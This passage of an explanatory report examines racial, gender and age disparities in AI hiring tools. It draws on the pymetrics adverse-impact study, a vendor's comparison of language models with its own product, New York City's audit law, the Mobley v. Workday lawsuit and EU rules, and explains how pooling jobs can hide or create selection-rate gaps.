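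If Black and Asian applicants to the flagged positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, Black applicants would have received 11,513 more recommendations and Asian applicants 29,320 more. Gender gaps were rare, with adverse impact on women in 17 positions and on men in one.

The gaps look larger when race and gender are combined. About 44 percent of Black women's applications and 35 percent of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact on their own group. Part of this increase is arithmetic, because the rule compares each group with the one selected at the highest rate, and splitting applicants into more groups tends to raise that rate.

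Stanford HAI's public summary, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), gives 26 percent as the share of Black applicants affected. That figure is actually the share of applications; the share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position is 31 percent. The researchers also write that the tools "increase racial bias", but they had no records of how the same employers would have chosen without pymetrics, so they cannot tell whether the gaps grew or shrank.

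### How pooling hides a gap

Combining all positions can hide a gap even when the same group is worse off in every position. In this example, Black applicants have an impact ratio of 0.75 for both jobs:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | 480 of 800 (60%) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Financial analyst | 60 of 200 (30%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 0.75 |
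| Both together | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.90 |

The model's recommendations fail the four-fifths rule for both jobs, and both gaps are statistically significant. The combined ratio passes because 80 percent of the Black applicants, but only 50 percent of the White applicants, applied for the warehouse job, where the model recommends a larger share of applicants.

When results are pooled across jobs, gaps in opposite directions can cancel out, as they did between mostly male and mostly female occupations in the *PNAS* study of AI-written résumés. Pooling can also create a gap where none exists within any job. If a system recommended Black and White applicants at equal rates within each job, but a larger share of Black applicants applied for the job with the lower rate, their combined rate would be lower.

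Grouping similar jobs can still hide adverse impact in individual positions. When Bommasani and colleagues combined positions by occupation, the impact ratio fell below 0.8 only for Black and Asian applicants to architecture and engineering jobs. For Black applicants to computing and mathematical jobs, the ratio was 0.81, although 8 of those 48 positions showed adverse impact.

Analyzing positions separately excludes many of them, because they have too few applicants from a group. For Black applicants, this excluded 974 of the 1,746 positions. The 10.6 percent therefore covers only the positions with enough data, and the rate among the rest is unknown.

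### Rejection by every employer

When many employers use the same vendor, the same people may be rejected everywhere they apply. Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10 percent were not recommended for any of them. Of the 522 who applied to ten, 4 percent, or only about 20 people, were not recommended for any.

If every application had the average 42 percent chance of rejection, regardless of who sent it, about 3 percent of people who sent four applications would be rejected every time (0.418⁴), as would about 0.02 percent of those who sent ten. Bommasani and colleagues calculated the expected rates more exactly, using each position's own rejection rate. The actual share of people rejected every time was higher than expected for every number of applications.

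The way pymetrics works explains some of this. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so every employer they applied to in that time judged the same results. There were also 42 models used for positions at more than one company, so an applicant who failed one of these models at one company would fail it at the others.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess may be specific to screening by one vendor. They compare it with Kline and colleagues' experiment on 108 large employers, where total rejection was about as common as it would be if employers decided independently. But that experiment could hardly have shown anything else, because its fictitious résumés varied at random from one application to the next. Bommasani and colleagues treated applications that shared a name and a few other details as coming from one person, but those applications had no consistent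 strengths or weaknesses for employers to agree on.

Separate human recruiters would also reject some people repeatedly, because applicants have lasting strengths and weaknesses. Suppose half of all applicants have a 10 percent chance of rejection at each employer, the other half have a 70 percent chance, and every employer decides independently. The average rejection rate is 40 percent. Among people who apply to four jobs, about 12 percent are rejected from all four, compared with 2.6 percent if everyone had the same chance. The pymetrics records contain no measure of ability, so researchers cannot use them to tell how much of the excess in repeated rejections comes from employers sharing a vendor.

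The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52. In a more realistic simulation, people applied only to models linked, through shared applicants, to the ones they had actually chosen. They needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected by every model below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

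Employers who use the same language model with similar prompts might also reject the same people. The pymetrics records cannot show whether this happens, because none of the models behind them take text as input.

### Limits of the pymetrics records

Only 40 percent of applicants stated their race, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate the total adverse impact. The results probably do understate the number of affected applications, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who stated their race differed from those who did not.

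The records are also international. London is the most common city, and US employment guidelines have no legal force for jobs there. The data end in 2022, before employers could have made much use of current language models.

The records do not include job performance either, so they cannot show whether the games identify good workers. This matters because an employer can defend an adverse impact by showing that the selection method is job-related. The records also cannot show why the gaps arose. The games include no questions about race, and pymetrics tries to remove group differences when it trains each model. But applicants may differ from the people whose results the company used to check for those differences, so a model that passes the check in development can still produce a gap in use.

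### A vendor's test of language models

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* tests nine language models on records of real candidates and compares them with Match Score, a product of the hiring-software company Eightfold. Four Eightfold employees wrote the paper.

The researchers sampled about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. They counted a candidate as successful if, for example, the employer had invited them to an on-site interview, made them an offer or hired them. These labels therefore reflect any bias in the employers' decisions. Before scoring, the researchers removed names, locations and contact details from the résumés. They then used each model's median score as the cut-off for selection.

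The table gives the lowest impact ratio for any group. Accuracy is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen successful candidate above an unsuccessful one, so guessing would give 0.50.

| Model | Accuracy | Lowest ratio by gender | Lowest ratio by race | Lowest ratio by race and gender together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
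| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.938 | 0.640 | 0.647 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.881 | 0.786 | 0.714 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.851 | 0.773 | 0.616 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.919 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.74 | 0.907 | 0.667 | 0.666 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.76 | 0.928 | 0.689 | 0.673 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

GPT-4o's ratio of 0.774 compares the selection rate of Native American candidates with that of Asian candidates, who were selected most often. Relative to Asian candidates, the ratio was 0.860 for Black candidates and 0.895 for White candidates. GPT-4o selected 65.9 percent of Black candidates and 68.5 percent of White candidates, a ratio of 0.96. The 0.774 figure therefore doesn't measure the gap between Black and White applicants, which is the gap most name experiments measure.

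The data do not establish the researchers' claim that "inherent bias" in the language models caused the gaps. The models never saw the candidates' names. They may have responded to other clues to race, or Asian candidates may have had more of the experience that the jobs required. The researchers could have used the success labels to compare only the successful candidates in each group, but they reported selection rates for all candidates. They also combined jobs from many industries, so the ratios partly depend on who applied for which job.

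Eightfold has a commercial interest in the conclusion that employers should prefer a specialised product to a general language model. Match Score also had an advantage in the test because it had learned from earlier hiring data, while the language models received only instructions. The researchers do not state whether recruiters saw Match Score's ratings when they chose whom to interview. If they did, the success labels would partly reflect those ratings. An independent test on the same records could show how much of Match Score's lead remains.

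GPT-4o selected 74.0 percent of White women and 69.9 percent of White men, but only 68.5 percent of all White candidates, most likely because White candidates who did not state their gender had lower scores. People who withhold demographic details can thus differ from those who provide them, which could also have affected the pymetrics results.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated tools that employers use in hiring decisions. Employers must also notify candidates in advance. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

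Audits under this law report impact ratios, but these may not show the gaps that Bommasani and colleagues found. The city's guidance lets a vendor give an auditor past data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge the data before calculating the ratios. An audit of pymetrics that followed this method could have reported an impact ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants without identifying the 82 positions with adverse impact. A passing ratio in a published audit therefore does not mean the tool passes for each job. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate the ratio separately for every position.

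The published audits also cover an unknown share of employers. Earlier research cited by Bommasani and colleagues found that employers can decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law, may have judged itself exempt, or may use no automated hiring tool. The published audits are therefore not a representative sample of hiring software.

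Mills reports that New York's state comptroller reviewed the first two years of the city's enforcement and in December 2025 called it ineffective. The comptroller found that complaints had gone to the wrong place and that officials had reviewed posted audits only superficially. The city agency has agreed to make most of the recommended changes.

### The Workday case

Lawsuits can give outsiders access to data that companies would not publish. The most prominent US case on AI hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its AI hiring tools and that all of them rejected him, some within hours.

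Workday supplies hiring software and argues that its customers make the decisions. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court let the discrimination claims go ahead because Workday could be an "agent" of the employers, who had plausibly delegated to it their usual task of rejecting and advancing candidates.

A judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed claims of disparate impact, as the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), relaying Reuters, reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

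In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to pursue the age claim together, and more than 15,000 have joined. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the legal test at this stage as a low bar. HR Dive reports that Workday argued that federal age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. The judge disagreed and, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, refused in July 2026 to let the company appeal immediately.

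The claims also cover race, sex and disability. In June 2026, the judge let the plaintiffs argue that the software screens out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies the allegations and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

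In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked for class certification, which would let them represent a much larger group of applicants. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the judge to break up the existing age group. A hearing on both requests is scheduled for March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings, in which the company argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the data they obtained do not include it. Without ages, even complete scores would not reveal a gap between age groups.

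Workday also points out that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence about the software, because most applications would fail with or without the disputed features. In 2024, Workday's recruiting system handled more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers, or about 13 applications per offer. A useful comparison would show how often older and younger applicants with similar qualifications advanced at each kind of employer.

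Gao and colleagues repeat the incorrect claim that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's AI screening. In the Reuters report in Claims Journal, that figure refers to AI hiring tools in general. About two thirds of the Fortune 500 are Workday customers, and they do not necessarily turn on the AI features.

Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs argue could indicate his race. Karvonen and Marks found that four language models favoured candidates from Morehouse and another historically Black college. This result supports the idea that a college can act as a proxy for race, but it does not support the allegation against Workday, whose features may work quite differently.

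### European rules and the legal use of testing

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, which places extra duties on the companies that supply them and the employers that use them. Bommasani and colleagues say these duties begin on August 2, 2026, the date originally set in the Act. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest, so employers may have to comply later than the original date.

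The racial categories and the 0.8 threshold in the pymetrics study come from US practice, so a European auditor could not simply adopt them. Calculating results separately for each position would still be useful in Europe, because pooling positions distorts selection rates whatever groups or threshold an auditor uses.

In the United States, a court may also ask whether another selection method would meet the employer's needs with less adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues could not answer this because they did not know which alternative models pymetrics could have built. An employer using a language model can test alternatives more easily by changing the prompt or the model, scoring the same applicants again, and comparing the adverse impact ratios and the quality of the shortlists.

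Some states give employers a reason to run such tests. Mills reports that, since October 2026, Connecticut employers have been unable to defend against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of an automated tool. The state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing, but testing does not guarantee protection.

### Combining records with experiments

Hiring records and name experiments measure different things, so their results can differ without either being wrong. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6 percent of positions, and they cite Kline and colleagues' estimate that applicants with distinctively Black names faced discrimination in 7 percent of positions. The first figure reflects every cause of unequal outcomes, while the second reflects only the effect of a name, so comparing them cannot show whether the hiring software discriminates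 more than recruiters do.

An auditor with access to a working hiring system and its past applications could answer both questions. Suppose a language model recommends 60 percent of White applicants and 50 percent of Black applicants for a job. The auditor scores every application again under a name that signals the other race. If the Black applicants' rate rises to 52 percent and the White applicants' rate falls to 58 percent, names account for about two of the ten points. The auditor could then change colleges, clubs and addresses in the same way. Any remaining gap could come from qualifications or from clues to race that the auditor missed.

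Nobody appears to have published an independent study that combines real applications, a language model in use and changes to the applicants' apparent identity. Gaebler and colleagues used real applications for teaching jobs, but the school district was not using their model. Bommasani and colleagues studied a deployed system and could run applicants through models again, but the system used game results, which contain no name to change.

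Such a study would need the exact model version, prompt and cut-off. It would also need applicants' race, gender and age, and records of whom recruiters interviewed and hired. Data on job performance would help show whether the model's criteria were justified, but they exist only for people the employer hired. The employer could reduce this problem by interviewing a small random sample of applicants the model rejected, without telling the interviewers which ones they were.

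The agreement between pymetrics and the researchers is one example of how such access could work. The company had 30 days to review a paper and could require the researchers to remove confidential information, but it could not block the findings. The agreement also barred the researchers from sharing the data and required them to delete it when their access ended, so other teams cannot easily check the results.

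Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will make other vendors less willing to share data. They want legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms. Voluntary access also biases the sample of companies studied, because those that expect a good result are more likely to agree.
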